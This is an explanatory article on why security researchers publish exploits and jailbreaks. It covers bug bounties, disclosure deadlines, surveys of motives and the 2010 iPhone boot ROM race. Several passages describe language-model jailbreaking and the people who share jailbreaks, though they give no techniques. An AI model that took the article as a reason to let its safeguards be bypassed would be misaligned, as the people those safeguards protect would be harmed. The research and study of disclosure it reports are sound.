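# Why security researchers publish jailbreaks and exploits: recognition, bounties and the race to be first

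## Jailbreaks, exploits and the rewards for publishing them

Security researchers look for flaws in software, phones and, more recently, AI models. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses such a flaw to do something the system's owner meant to prevent. For example, a doctored video file might give its sender control of a phone. A proof of concept is published code showing that a flaw is exploitable, which may or may not be ready for use in attacks. A small file that makes a media player crash on demand shows that the flaw is real, but a thief would still have to do most of the work of turning it into an attack. A zero-day is a flaw that has no fix when it becomes known or when somebody uses it. One example is a browser flaw that criminals use to break into laptops before the browser's maker knows about it.

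The word "jailbreak" has two meanings. A device jailbreak is a tool that removes the maker's restrictions from a phone or other device. The person who runs it is usually the owner, who may want to install an app that Apple's store does not carry. A model jailbreak is an input or method that gets an AI model to give help its safeguards are meant to block, such as instructions for making a bomb. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of blocked requests.

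### Report, publish, sell or keep

Whoever finds a flaw can report it to the vendor (the company or project behind the product), publish it, sell it or keep it.

Security researchers used to earn almost nothing for reporting flaws. Bug bounty programmes pay or credit outsiders for doing so, usually only the first to report each flaw. Netscape offered cash for security bugs in a test version of its browser in 1995, but the idea became popular only in 2004, when Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, began paying $500 for critical flaws, according to *Lawyers, Bugs, and Money*, an oral history of the trade (Fisher, 2021). By 2021 the top public bounties had reached six figures. Shashank Kumar, an engineering student in India, paid for an entire degree with bounties, as he said in BuzzFeed News' *The Hackers Of The World Want More Rewards For Fixing The Internet*. Bounties can also lead to a job. Reginaldo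 Silva, a software engineer in Brazil, took up Facebook's programme as a sideline, drew the attention of recruiters, and later helped manage the programme.

Publishing can earn researchers recognition and sometimes a job, even if it doesn't pay them directly. As a student, Pedram Amini posted a few advisories to Bugtraq and Full Disclosure, the mailing lists where researchers then announced their finds. The security firm iDefense, which was searching those lists for contributors, gave him his first job after graduation. Publishing can also put pressure on an institution that has ignored a quieter warning. Chris Rock, an Australian whom companies pay to attack their own systems, spent a year on weaknesses in how authorities register deaths. When the Australian authorities left the weaknesses unfixed after an earlier talk, he presented the subject at DEF CON, the large hacker conference in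 Las Vegas, hoping to shame them into acting. He told BuzzFeed News that he had done the work for fun and wanted no pay for it: "The acknowledgment part is really enough for most of us."

Researchers can make the most money by selling their exploits. Exploit brokers buy exploits and resell them, mostly to governments. In 2015 one broker, Zerodium, offered $1 million for a weakness in Apple's newest operating system. Lucas Adamski, who directed security engineering at Mozilla, told Fisher that buyers on the underground market pay a premium for exclusivity and for a working exploit rather than just a flaw. Exclusivity requires the seller to stay quiet, and a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) makes this a contractual duty by forbidding them to publish or share what they found. Sellers can make a living and even build a reputation among buyers, but they give up public credit and any chance of embarrassing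 the vendor into better security practices.

Researchers who keep a flaw secret normally gain nothing but the private pleasure of having it, but Charlie Miller won a prize with one he had kept. Miller is a four-time winner of Pwn2Own, a contest in which researchers break into current products for prizes. One year he prepared two exploits for Apple's Safari browser, then learned that the rules allowed him only one win. He saw nothing to gain by reporting the second exploit, so he kept it, and a year later it still worked and he won with it. As Miller points out, Safari's users were vulnerable during that year to anyone else who had found the same flaw. He and two colleagues also withheld flaws in protest, under the slogan "No More Free Bugs", to get vendors to pay for them. By his account, many researchers did stop reporting, and the vendors were delighted, because fewer reports meant fewer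 patches and made their software look safer than it was.

### How credit gets onto the record

Vendors thank finders by name in security advisories, the notices that go out with a fix. Most flaws also receive a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, a public register that gives each flaw a standard label. The number doesn't name the finder, but researchers list their CVEs much as academics list their papers. In *Stagefright*, a talk at the Black Hat conference, Drake (2015) showed ten bugs under seven CVE numbers on a single slide. Such talks also earn researchers credit, probably the kind their peers remember best. The code-hosting company GitHub ranks researchers on a leaderboard and gives out badges. Facebook has hired many of its top security staff from among the people who reported the most bugs to it.

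Nearly all of these records date from publication. With a few exceptions, outsiders can't see the private report that came months earlier. *SoK* (2026) notes that the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), which buys flaws from independent researchers and passes them to vendors, publishes the date of each report alongside the date of release. Project Zero, Google's in-house team for finding flaws, went further in July 2025, when Willis (2025) announced that it would publish the vendor, product and filing date within about a week of each report, without technical details.

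### From full disclosure to fixed deadlines

Full disclosure means publishing the details of a flaw without waiting for the vendor. Researchers had a practical reason to do this in the 1990s and early 2000s, because vendors tended to ignore private reports or respond through lawyers. Members of the L0pht hacker collective took the matter to politicians in 1998, telling a panel of US senators that they could shut down the internet in 30 minutes. Alex Rice, later chief technology officer of the bounty company HackerOne, told BuzzFeed News that his circle published flaws to everybody at once and hoped that some companies would patch them. He said criminals often acted on the news faster than defenders.

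Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately to the vendor and publishing after a fix or an agreed date. *FLARE-AI* (2026) traces the practice back three decades and credits much of its method to the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which acts as a go-between for finders and vendors. In the older form of the practice, the vendor chose the publication date. Google's researchers worked that way for more than ten years, but Project Zero (2019) describes the results as not "particularly compelling" because many fixes took over six months and some flaws were never fixed. The team therefore decided to publish details 90 days after reporting a flaw, whether or not a patch existed. By July 2025 it had applied this rule to 2,131 flaws and published only 95 of them without a patch. One vendor's response time on the same product fell by 40% over seven years, which is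 consistent with the team's claim that deadlines work, though vendors had other reasons to get faster in those years.

Google's Project Zero has changed its disclosure rule repeatedly. According to MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015), the team published flaws in Apple and Microsoft products after both companies missed the deadline, and the resulting dispute led to a 14-day grace period for vendors that had already scheduled a patch. In 2020, the team began withholding details for the full 90 days even when a fix came early, as ITPro reported in *Google’s Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures*. From 2021, Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gave users 30 days to install a fix before the team published the details.

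Most of that ended in November 2026, when Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced a flat 90 days from report to publication, falling to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. She argued that AI models have made it more likely that several parties will find the same bug, and that attackers using them can work out a flaw from its patch almost at once, so secrecy after a fix protects nobody. Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the company's disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting in January 2027. Anthropic, too, cited more frequent rediscovery.

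It is doubtful that vendors can keep up. *SoK* finds that the time they take to fix vulnerabilities has not changed. ZDI gives vendors 120 days, but the median fix in the latest quarter took 148, though that figure is based on only 28 cases. Google's Chrome, one of the faster projects, took a median of 36 to 45 days to fix vulnerabilities reported by outsiders in 2026. At that pace, it would miss a 30-day deadline more often than not. Fixes came faster, in 16 to 26 days, for reports that named an AI system as the finder.

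These norms are voluntary in most of the world, with China the large exception. Since September 2021, Chinese rules have forbidden researchers to publish vulnerability details before a fix is available, or to share them with any overseas organisation except the vendor, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026). The norms for AI models are still new. Academics published the first attack for copying a model through its public interface in 2016, but no vendor said it would accept reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023, according to *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025). Researchers who find a model jailbreak have often had nowhere obvious to report it and received no CVE number for it.

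### Priority and status

Priority is recognition for having found something first. Scientists have fought over it since well before Newton and Leibniz disputed who invented the calculus, and in 1957 the sociologist Robert Merton offered an explanation. He argued that scientists owe their colleagues original work and must also give the results away, so the only property a discoverer keeps in a discovery is the recognition for it. A scientist who comes second loses nearly all of that recognition, however good the work. Merton pointed out that bystanders with nothing to gain often joined these disputes, which suggested that people objected because they felt a rule had been broken, not only because someone's pride was hurt. *The reward system of science* quotes him as saying that science has "an elaborate system for allocating rewards" to those who live up to its norms.

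Much of this carries over to security research. Once an exploit is published, it belongs to everyone, and the finder keeps only the credit for finding it. Researchers also risk coming second. Amini, who later helped found ZDI, remembers three researchers in three parts of the world submitting the same bug at around the same time. (A later section gives measured rates of duplicate discovery.) But the scientists Merton described had no broker offering them a million dollars to keep a finding secret, and in most fields prompt publication puts no third party at risk.

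Status competition is rivalry for rank among peers, in which one person's rise is another's fall. It is easily confused with reputation used as a signal to employers, which doesn't depend on outranking anyone. Amini's mailing-list posts showed iDefense that their author could do the work, and they would have shown it just as well if ten other students had posted too. The two motives differ in how much it hurts to come second. Somebody who independently finds a difficult flaw a week after a rival has shown employers the same skill but has lost the race. Jeff Moss, the founder of DEF CON, named both motives when he told BuzzFeed News that hackers are drawn to bounty programmes by public recognition, building a résumé and the acknowledgment of peers. Because the motives usually occur together, a claim that status is at work needs evidence from behaviour. Four signs are useful, but each has an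 innocent explanation to rule out.

1. Racing rivals. A finder hurries, or drops a plan to wait, because somebody else is close. (The finder may also reason that a secret about to come out is no longer worth keeping.)
2. Timing a release for attention. The finding appears on the day of a product launch or a big conference and not when the fix is ready. Conference dates are fixed far in advance, though, so some coincidences are only that.
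3. Disputing credit. The finder complains in public about who got named, and goes on complaining when no money or job depends on the answer.
4. Giving up money for recognition. A finder turns down a sale, or a bounty with secrecy terms, in order to publish. Conscience can produce exactly the same choice.

Dino Dai Zovi, co-winner of the first Pwn2Own in 2007, told Fisher, "I'm in this to show off." He let his teammate keep the prize laptop, but he had just bought the same model, and he was happy to talk when ZDI offered $10,000 the next day for the details.

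### Joshua Drake and Project Zero

Joshua Drake's case is harder to interpret. Drake, a researcher at the mobile security company Zimperium, found a set of flaws in Stagefright, the part of Android that handles video, and sent them to Google with patches in early April 2015. He asked those involved to keep quiet for 90 days, although Zimperium's own policy was 30. Google offered $1,000 and, after some haggling, paid $1,337, which spells "leet" (elite) in hacker slang. Miller told him that a government would have paid over a million. In July Drake said the flaws could affect more than 950 million devices, and in August he presented the details at Black Hat. He held back his exploit code until September to give Google time to distribute fixes, according to a news report that Vulners reposted.

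In mid-September that year, Project Zero published its own working Stagefright exploit. "It's the feeling of getting scooped," Drake told BuzzFeed News. It seemed to him that the team had rushed something out because of his research.

Nobody had beaten Drake to the original flaws. Brand (2015), the Project Zero post in question, names him as their finder in its second paragraph. It exploits a different flaw, a mistake in the patch for one of Drake's bugs, which several parties had noticed independently. Drake's August slides demonstrated an attack on Android 4.0 and rated the newer versions exploitable "in theory". Project Zero took the next step when Brand showed a working attack on Android 5.0.

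In a second talk titled *Stagefright* the following year, Drake recalled that the disclosure had gone viral and made the national press. That publicity was already a very strong signal to employers, yet he still minded about the credit, which suggests he cared about his standing among peers. His other choices suggest other motives. He tripled the waiting period, which someone racing to be first would not do, and he gave a moral reason for not selling, which he compared to selling a loaded gun and then claiming not to know what would happen. Of the four signs, only the credit dispute is clearly present on Drake's side. It was Google that he accused of racing.

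### A small model of publishing or waiting

A little arithmetic shows why a finder who cares about credit may refuse to wait. The numbers are an illustration and measure nothing. Suppose that publishing today earns credit worth C. Waiting T days for a fix earns C plus an expected bounty pB, where B is the bounty and p the chance that the vendor pays it, but only if no rival publishes first. If rivals turn up at random at an average rate of λ per day, the chance that none appears within T days is e^(−λT). Waiting is then worth

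e^(−λT) × (C + pB),

which beats C only when λT is smaller than ln(1 + pB/C).

With C = 10, pB = 5 and T = 90, waiting is worthwhile only if λ is below ln(1.5)/90, or about 0.0045 per day, which means that rivals find the flaw less often than about once in 222 days. A finder who values credit more has less reason to wait. With C = 100 and the same bounty, rivals would have to find the flaw less often than once in five years. Shorter deadlines make waiting more attractive. With T = 30 and the original values, it is worthwhile as long as rivals find the flaw less often than once in 74 days. Google and Anthropic defend their new deadlines as protection for users, but the change also makes waiting less risky for anyone who fears being beaten.

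If credit instead dated from the private report, and everyone honoured that date, a finder who waited would keep C whatever rivals did and could lose at most the bounty. Waiting would then be worth C + e^(−λT) × pB, which is more than C at any λ.

| Average gap between rival finds | Chance that none appears in 90 days | Value of waiting, credit to first publisher | Value of waiting, credit from report date |
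|---|---|---|---|
| 365 days | 78% | 11.7 | 13.9 |
| 222 days | 67% | 10.0 | 13.3 |
| 90 days | 37% | 5.5 | 11.8 |
| 30 days | 5% | 0.7 | 10.2 |

Publishing immediately is worth 10 in every row. The model leaves out a good deal, including harm to users and the influence of conference dates. The runner-up also gets nothing in the model, which is harsher than in practice.

The word "honour" is the difficult one. Galileo and Hooke also wanted credit for discoveries they were not ready to reveal, so they published them as anagrams, which established a date without revealing anything to rivals and could be unscrambled later. Project Zero's early notices serve part of the same purpose, but they name only a product, so they cannot prove which flaw the team had found. They would not have helped Drake in any case, because his date on the original flaws was never in dispute, and a dated report on one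 flaw gives its finder no claim to a mistake someone else later makes in the patch.

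## What researchers say motivates them

Joshua Drake said openly that he felt scooped, but a single case can't show how common the feeling is. Several teams have asked larger groups of researchers why they do the work, and in most of the answers, money, learning and fun rank well ahead of reputation.

### Bounty hunters

Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues questioned people who look for flaws through bug bounty programmes for *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem* (2023). In 2019 they asked 56 hunters to list, in their own words, the benefits of the work, its annoyances and how they chose between programmes. They reduced the answers to 54 factors, ten of them benefits, and asked 159 hunters to rate the importance of each on a seven-point scale. They also interviewed 24 hunters about their reasons.

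The team didn't average the ratings, because the step from "moderately" to "very important" may not be the same size as the step from "very" to "extremely". They looked only at which of two factors each person rated higher, and fitted a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning paired comparisons into a ranking. The model gives each factor a worth, π. The chance that a hunter prefers factor j to factor k is then

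π_j / (π_j + π_k).

Money has a worth of 0.191 and reputation 0.048, so under the model a hunter would prefer money to reputation about 80% of the time (0.191 / (0.191 + 0.048)). The last column of the table shows the results of the same formula for the other benefits.

| Benefit | Hunters who listed it unprompted (of 56) | Worth | Chance of beating reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 42 | 0.191 | 80% |
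| Learning | 32 | 0.170 | 78% |
| Enjoyment | 20 | 0.140 | 74% |
| Protection from legal action | 4 | 0.118 | 71% |
| Flexible work | 16 | 0.095 | 66% |
| Career | 11 | 0.091 | 65% |
| Community | 3 | 0.071 | 60% |
| Altruism | 5 | 0.062 | 56% |
| Reputation | 14 | 0.048 | – |
| Merchandise and other non-cash rewards | 4 | 0.013 | 21% |

Reputation ranked ninth out of ten motivations. This surprised the team, because earlier researchers had suggested it might rival money. It did better when hunters answered without prompting. Fourteen of the 56 listed it, more than listed career prospects and almost three times as many as listed altruism. Hunters seem to think of reputation easily, but few rate it highly once they see the alternatives.

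The survey defined reputation narrowly, with examples such as earning platform points and building a following. Researchers who care about being first, or about the respect of a few rivals, might not recognise their motive in that definition. Respondents probably reported some of the pleasure of recognition under other headings. One interviewee said a good thing about meeting other hunters in person was that "people seem to recognize you, and everyone wants to be your friend."

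Hunters also want a reputation for its practical benefits. Nine interviewees said that programmes don't take reports from unknown hunters seriously, and five said that a good record brings invitations to private programmes. The 159 raters ranked those invitations fourth among 13 platform features and the reputation system itself twelfth. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025) found preliminary evidence that reporters with higher reputations do tend to get slightly more favourable decisions on their bounty reports.

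Bug bounty hunters seem to value reading other people's disclosed bugs more than being able to publish their own. They ranked the chance to read disclosed bugs third among the platform features, because they learn from them. They ranked secrecy terms that might stop them from publishing fourteenth among 16 annoyances, below boredom and lack of time.

The bounty platforms run larger surveys of their own, which Akgul and colleagues regard as marketing that nobody has independently verified. In 2024, 77% of the researchers surveyed by HackerOne named income as a motive and 64% named learning. In HackerOne's earlier survey, *The 2021 Hacker Report*, learning came first at 85%, ahead of money at 76%. In the same survey, 57% of hackers who worked on disclosure programmes, which accept reports but generally pay nothing, said they did so to build their reputation on the platform.

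Bugcrowd's *Inside the Mind of a Hacker* (2026) draws on more than 2,000 responses from the company's own platform. When asked which words best described why they hack, 74% of respondents chose financial gain, 36% "for the greater good" and 29% "for recognition". Only 5% chose "clout/street cred". The percentages fit two explanations. People who want admiration may pick "recognition" because "clout" sounds vain, or many hackers may want acknowledgement while few care about their rank.

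*From Breakers to Builders* (2025), a survey of 386 security professionals, reports that curiosity and exposure to the subject shape the attitudes behind hunters' intentions. This fits the high rating for learning, but it doesn't distinguish acknowledgement from rank as motives either.

### People who attack language models

Money was a less likely motive for the 28 people interviewed for *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023), since most attacked models in their own time. The interviews took place between December 2022 and January 2023, in the first weeks after ChatGPT's release. The researchers approached the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking, then asked them to suggest others. Some interviewees tested models professionally. Others were artists, students or software developers, and one did inventory at a weed farm.

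The researchers' usual reasons were curiosity and fun. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" one said. Another described falling into a trance of trial and error for an hour or two without meaning to start. Many also worried about what the models might do. One wanted the public to see that the safeguards would "break down immediately" against a clever opponent, so that nobody would believe OpenAI's chief executive had the technology under control. That is a reason to publish a jailbreak rather than report it privately, since a private report wouldn't change what the public believes.

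The interviewees described the work as shared. One said the whole scene was perhaps a dozen people on Twitter who took up each other's ideas, as in improvised comedy. They were also careful about credit. The writer of a blog post that collected jailbreaks made a point of telling the interviewers that most of the examples came from other people. One would expect this where credit matters a great deal, since refusing credit for another person's idea follows the rule that Merton saw behind priority disputes. It could also show indifference to credit.

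When the interviewers asked directly about motives other than interest and enjoyment, "many" interviewees (in this study, between 7 and 13 of the 28) mentioned the social credit for adding something valuable to the discussion, or the attention their posts received. One recalled a tweet that about 100,000 people saw. Another hoped that somebody would hire him. A third, who used to perform improvised comedy, enjoyed "the whole cycle" of publishing something, watching the response and replying to it. The audience was part of the fun for him, so he would have to split a single motive if a survey listed "enjoyment" and "reputation" separately.

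Inie and colleagues recruited people who shared their jailbreaks openly, and they defined the activity as involving sharing and excluding malice. People who kept jailbreaks private or used them to do harm were therefore unlikely to take part, which is partly why the interviewees seem cooperative and well-meaning.

### People who write exploit code

For *Oh, what people would do with my knife?* (2026), Al Alsadi, Kustosch and colleagues interviewed 16 people who develop proof-of-concept exploits. Most were penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their systems. To guard against boasting, the team checked many claims against public vulnerability records, and some interviewees demonstrated their exploits on screen.

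Many of the answers expressed pride in the craft. One developer said that writing an exploit proves you understand the flaw, and added, "Ego plays a role here." Another said he most enjoyed writing weaponised exploits, which are ready for use in an attack, but he may wait a year or two, until everything is fixed, before releasing them. Others described exploits as a way to get flaws repaired. According to Al Alsadi and colleagues, an older study, *Hackers vs. Testers* by Votipka and colleagues (2018), compared independent hackers with software testers and showed that people use proofs of concept to validate a flaw when they have no contact with the software's developers.

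Writing an exploit and publishing it are separate choices. Six of the 16 researchers had published no proofs of concept, though one of them said he had written 2,000 and another said 300. They can't have gained public recognition from writing this code, although colleagues and clients may have admired it. The knife in the paper's title comes from one of the six, who compared an exploit to a knife that can be used to feed a family or kill somebody, and said that whoever uses it is responsible.

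Al Alsadi and colleagues conclude that what happens to a finished exploit depends more on the vendor's behaviour than on anything else. One developer reported a flaw to Microsoft, received no reward or sign of interest, and put his script on the web. A patch arrived three days later. Another reported flaws in some smart lights, and the maker told him to go away. Al Alsadi and colleagues say both developers turned to publication to press for a fix. Researchers who lose trust in vendors may also disclose less. One developer rarely gives vendors his code because he has heard of submissions appearing online a few days later.

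The paper doesn't count how many developers changed course because of a vendor, and it relies heavily on one man, the developer who published the Microsoft script and mentioned ego. He used to sell exploits, and he once kept a Facebook flaw for his own use for about two months, until the company fixed it. He has since turned to reporting flaws, partly in the hope of getting a job at a company like Facebook. He has had nearly all the motives discussed here at some point, so it is risky to give any researcher a single label.

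Al Alsadi and colleagues also describe a "recognition paradox" in which the security community celebrates people who find flaws but stigmatises those who write exploits for them. If they are right, someone seeking status would do best to announce the flaw and withhold the code. They make this claim in their discussion without saying how many interviewees described the pattern, so it is better treated as a hypothesis.

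### How much of the status explanation survives

These studies suggest that recognition is a common motive but seldom the main one. A quarter of the hunters in the listing survey named reputation, 29% of Bugcrowd's respondents chose recognition, and between a quarter and a half of Inie's interviewees mentioned social credit. The questions differ too much for a close comparison. None of the studies measured whether people wanted to outrank their peers, but if rivalry drove the field, reputation would probably have ranked higher than ninth out of ten.

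Money may have come first among bounty hunters because people who care more about recognition may never join a bounty programme. That wouldn't explain why reputation also came behind learning, enjoyment, community and altruism, none of which pays directly. In a Bradley–Terry model, removing one item doesn't change the order of the others, so reputation would still rank eighth out of nine without money.

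The sample was also biased in the other direction. Akgul and colleagues found most of their 159 raters by messaging hunters who had a public bug report, listed a Twitter account and accepted messages from strangers. These hunters probably care more about public attention than the average hunter does. Of the 115 raters whose bounty income the paper gives, 90 earned less than $30,000 a year, though 64 of the 159 lived in South Asia, where that sum buys more.

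A better objection is that people don't like to admit wanting status. Inie's interviewees talked about social credit when somebody asked them directly, and Bugcrowd's respondents avoided the word "clout". One of Al Alsadi's developers said, "I honestly couldn't care too much about actually disclosing stuff," yet he has made 40 to 50 proofs of concept public and shares them on LinkedIn, a site people use to impress employers. (He was explaining why he doesn't threaten vendors with deadlines, so the remark may be narrower than it sounds.)

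But respondents who wanted to look good would also have exaggerated their altruism, and the hunters ranked altruism eighth, just above reputation. They readily admitted wanting money. Vanity may embarrass people more than greed does, in which case reputation should have ranked higher, though nobody knows by how much. Its measured worth would have to quadruple to equal that of money. The objection weakens the survey as evidence against status as a motive, but it provides no evidence for status, because if a researcher's denial counted as a sign of hidden ambition, no answer could count against the theory.

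Survey designers can partly overcome people's reluctance to admit a sensitive motive by using a list experiment. They give half the respondents a list of harmless motives and the other half the same list plus a sensitive one, such as "to be seen as better than other researchers". Each person reports only how many items apply, not which ones. If the average is 2.1 for the shorter list and 2.5 for the longer one, about 40% of people hold the sensitive motive. The method needs a large sample. If individual counts have a standard deviation of one item, 159 respondents would give a margin of error of about 31 percentage points, and 2,000 would reduce it to about 9. Bugcrowd's survey is large enough to try this method.

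The most serious gap is that the bounty surveys leave out people who publish outside the programmes. Hunters who can't accept secrecy terms have good reason to leave or never join, so it's not surprising that those who remain hardly mind them. The surveys also cover why people hack rather than why they publish, and someone can hack for money but publish for credit. Al Alsadi and colleagues asked developers why they made their code public, but they spoke to only 16 people, six of whom had never done so.

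Status could still explain why independent researchers publish, including those who post exploits or jailbreaks under their own names. The two interview studies give this some support, since they record ego and social credit as motives alongside fun, concern about harm and anger at vendors. The explanation is hard to defend for security researchers in general, because thousands of them work through bounty programmes and the best survey of that group points to other motives.

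### What behaviour could settle

When researchers have to give something up to make a choice, that choice is better evidence of their motives than what they say. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) studied such choices at Google in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*. In July 2024, Google roughly tripled the top rewards in a programme where they had hardly changed since 2013. The study examined 957 bugs from 487 researchers over the 18 months before the increase and the six months starting that July, and compared the programme with two others at Google whose rewards stayed the same.

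After Google raised its rewards, it received about 13 more bugs a month, a rise of roughly 37%, although the team couldn't firmly establish that the higher rewards caused the overall rise. The evidence was better for high-value bugs. Veterans focused more on these, and a few very productive newcomers joined. Money evidently motivates some of the best researchers, which supports what bug hunters say about themselves. But a record bounty is also something to boast about, and Google changed only the money, so the study can't show how the same people would respond to a change in recognition.

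A vendor could measure how much finders value public credit by offering each one a choice between $5,000 with a public thank-you and a larger, randomly chosen sum without one. If half of those offered an extra $2,000 gave up the thank-you, the typical finder would value public credit at $2,000.

Part of that price would reflect the value of credit in a job search. To separate it out, the vendor could give every finder a private certificate to show employers. Finders who then gave up public credit for almost nothing would have mainly wanted it for their careers, while those who still held out for $2,000 would have cared about being seen. The vendor could also offer some finders sole credit and others joint credit with a second person who had found the same flaw independently. Sole credit adds little proof of skill, so a willingness to pay for it would be fairly direct evidence of rivalry.

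Researchers could also use existing records to study motives without an experiment. Al Alsadi and colleagues report that developers often post exploits anonymously. A developer can build a reputation among peers under a lasting pseudonym, but gains almost none from a name used once and abandoned. Counting the public exploits released under such throwaway names could therefore set an upper limit on the share of releases that a desire for recognition can explain.

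## The race to release iPhone jailbreaks

In October 2010, two sides raced to release competing iPhone jailbreaks. Both had working exploits and publicly explained their actions, so the race is better evidence of what researchers do when a rival is about to come first than a survey could easily provide.

Both exploits used flaws in the boot ROM, the permanent code that runs first when an iPhone starts and checks that whatever loads next comes from Apple. Apple can fix most flaws with a software update, but according to Softpedia's *iPhone Boot ROM Exploits And Then There Were Two* (2010), it can correct boot ROM flaws only in newly made devices. A boot ROM jailbreak therefore works on an older phone for as long as the owner keeps it.

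Boot ROM flaws are scarce. The boot ROM is a small program with few jobs, so it has few places for mistakes, and once someone publishes a flaw, Apple can correct it in the next chip. Jailbreakers called releasing a flaw "burning" it, since others could then no longer save it for a future phone.

### October 2010

On 8 September 2010 the Chronic Dev Team, a group of jailbreakers, announced a boot ROM exploit that it later named SHAtter. It then promised to release a jailbreak called greenpois0n on 10 October at 10:10:10 GMT, according to iClarified's *greenpois0n jailbreak will be released sunday october 10th update* (2010). The tool would work only on the newest devices, such as the iPhone 4 and the first iPad.

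George Hotz, a well-known iPhone hacker who seemed to have retired, had a different boot ROM exploit. According to a message from team member p0sixninja, reported in iPhone in Canada's *Geohot Set to Release limera1n to Jailbreak All Devices on iOS 4.1* (2010), Hotz contacted the team the day after it announced its release date about including his exploit in greenpois0n. He then advertised his own tool, limera1n, for release on 11 October.

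Hotz released limera1n on 9 October, a day ahead of the Chronic Dev team. In his release note, which appears in iClarified's *Geohot Posts More Details About Limera1n, Release Today?* (2010), he described it as six months in the making and "released today to get chronicdev to do the right thing". He apparently wanted the team to keep its SHAtter exploit secret. Some people suspected Hotz of stealing that exploit until they saw that limera1n used another flaw.

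The Chronic Dev Team halted its release, rebuilt greenpois0n on Hotz's flaw and published it on 12 October, as Engadget's *Chronic Dev Team releases greenpois0n jailbreak tool* (2010) reported. In a statement quoted in iClarified's *iPhone Dev-Team Posts On the Limera1n Jailbreak Surprise* (2010), the iPhone Dev-Team, a separate group, called releasing SHAtter now "a complete waste of a perfectly good bootrom hole". It argued that limera1n already opened every device that SHAtter could, so publishing SHAtter as well would give owners nothing and help Apple close it.

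The saved exploit, SHAtter, did not work on the next device. When the iPad 2 went on sale in March 2011, MuscleNerd of the iPhone Dev-Team found that Apple had compiled its boot ROM a year earlier and that neither limera1n nor SHAtter worked on it, according to iClarified's *iPad 2 is Not Susceptible to LimeRa1n or SHAtter Jailbreaks* (2011). The iPhone Wiki's *SHA-1 Image Segment Overflow* dates the discovery of SHAtter to May 2010, so Apple had closed the flaw about two months before the team found it. Holding SHAtter back was still sensible, because nobody outside Apple could have known this in October.

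### Rivalry or thrift

Hotz certainly raced to release his tool. The iPhone Dev-Team said that he had held the underlying exploit for months and put the tool together in just over a day, and noted his "dramatic and competitive style". An iClarified reader suspected that he would never have published if the Chronic Dev Team had not announced a date.

But his stated reason also fits much of what he did. He had approached the team before competing with it. MuscleNerd's comments on the iPad 2 suggest that Hotz had guessed Apple already knew about limera1n's flaw, which would have made it the right one to use first. Hotz also had a second exploit that could have made limera1n untethered, meaning that the jailbreak would survive a restart without help from a computer. According to iClarified's *Geohot Has Another Untethered Jailbreak Exploit* (2010), he saved that exploit by using the work of comex,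 another jailbreaker, instead. He credited comex in the release note. If he had only wanted to display his skill, he would have used his own exploit.

The release date Hotz first advertised, 11 October, is harder to explain. By then greenpois0n would have been out for a day, and limera1n would have revealed a second flaw without keeping the first one secret. Perhaps Hotz meant the date as a threat, to make the team negotiate. Moving the release to 9 October let him keep SHAtter secret and also come first, so the change fits either motive. Most plausibly, he published when he did because of the rival's deadline, and his wish to avoid revealing flaws unnecessarily influenced which exploits he used.

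The Chronic Dev Team chose its release date for effect, another sign of competition for status. One iClarified reader complained that the tool seemed to be ready earlier and that the team had made people wait for a "fancy date". But once limera1n was out, the team gave up the chance to demonstrate its own exploit and built on a rival's. Unlike the runner-up in the publish-or-wait model, the team still had a different flaw to save for later.

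Saving the exploit required several people to keep quiet. By December there were reports that SHAtter had leaked, and the jailbreakers were arguing in public. A reader's comment on iClarified (2010) quotes comex as threatening to email the real exploit to Steve Jobs unless p0sixninja and MuscleNerd stopped. This was presumably a joke, but anyone who held the exploit could have made it useless to the others by disclosing it.

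The rivalry was also partly a game. In 2011 p0sixninja challenged Hotz to a race to extract the iPad 2's boot ROM, saying that "a worthy opponent" might make him work harder. iClarified's *Geohot Accepts Challenge to Dump iPad 2 Bootrom* (2011) reported that Hotz accepted, although he didn't yet own an iPad 2.

### What owners gained and lost

Because of the race, more people got jailbreaks. Limera1n and the rebuilt greenpois0n both worked on the iPhone 3GS and the third-generation iPod touch, which the original greenpois0n would not have supported. Owners of the newest devices got a jailbreak a day early.

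They also got unfinished software. Hotz released limera1n as a test version for Windows only, and the iPhone Dev-Team warned that it had problems. The group told anyone who used ultrasn0w, a program that frees an iPhone from its mobile carrier, not to run limera1n yet, because updating the phone to use it could remove the carrier unlock, "possibly forever". Greenpois0n came out two days late, also for Windows only, and some people had trouble with it too.

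Being first brought Hotz criticism as well as admiration. In the comments on the iPhone in Canada article, one reader thanked him for helping people with older devices, but others called him arrogant or accused him of seeking publicity. One hoped that the two sides would not release both exploits. Jailbreakers who wanted their peers' respect therefore had a reason to publish flaws, but also to reveal no more of them than necessary.

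This is a "waste" only for people who want to jailbreak, though. Other iPhone owners are better off when Apple learns of a flaw and fixes it, because somebody else may be using it to break into phones. In February 2013, for example, people downloaded the evasi0n jailbreak more than seven million times in four days. Six weeks later Apple patched four of the six flaws it used, which protected everybody who installed the update and ended the jailbreak for new phones.

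### Brokers, Apple and the price of going public

Hotz asked for donations but didn't insist on them. Five years later, Zerodium offered $1 million for an exploit against iOS 9. Apple announced a bounty programme in 2016 with rewards of up to $200,000, and within days another broker, Exodus Intelligence, offered $500,000 for the same kinds of flaws, according to The Hill's *Apple bug bounty outbid by private broker, but does that matter?* Apple has since raised its rewards.

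A researcher who took Apple's top reward instead of selling to Exodus gave up $300,000. Alex Rice of HackerOne told The Hill that moral qualms or secrecy terms might lead someone to do so. He added that the best-paying buyers also demand "non-remediation", which leaves the flaw open for the next person who finds it. Rice argued that even researchers who care only about money can earn more by taking the lower offer, because publicity brings business to them or their employers.

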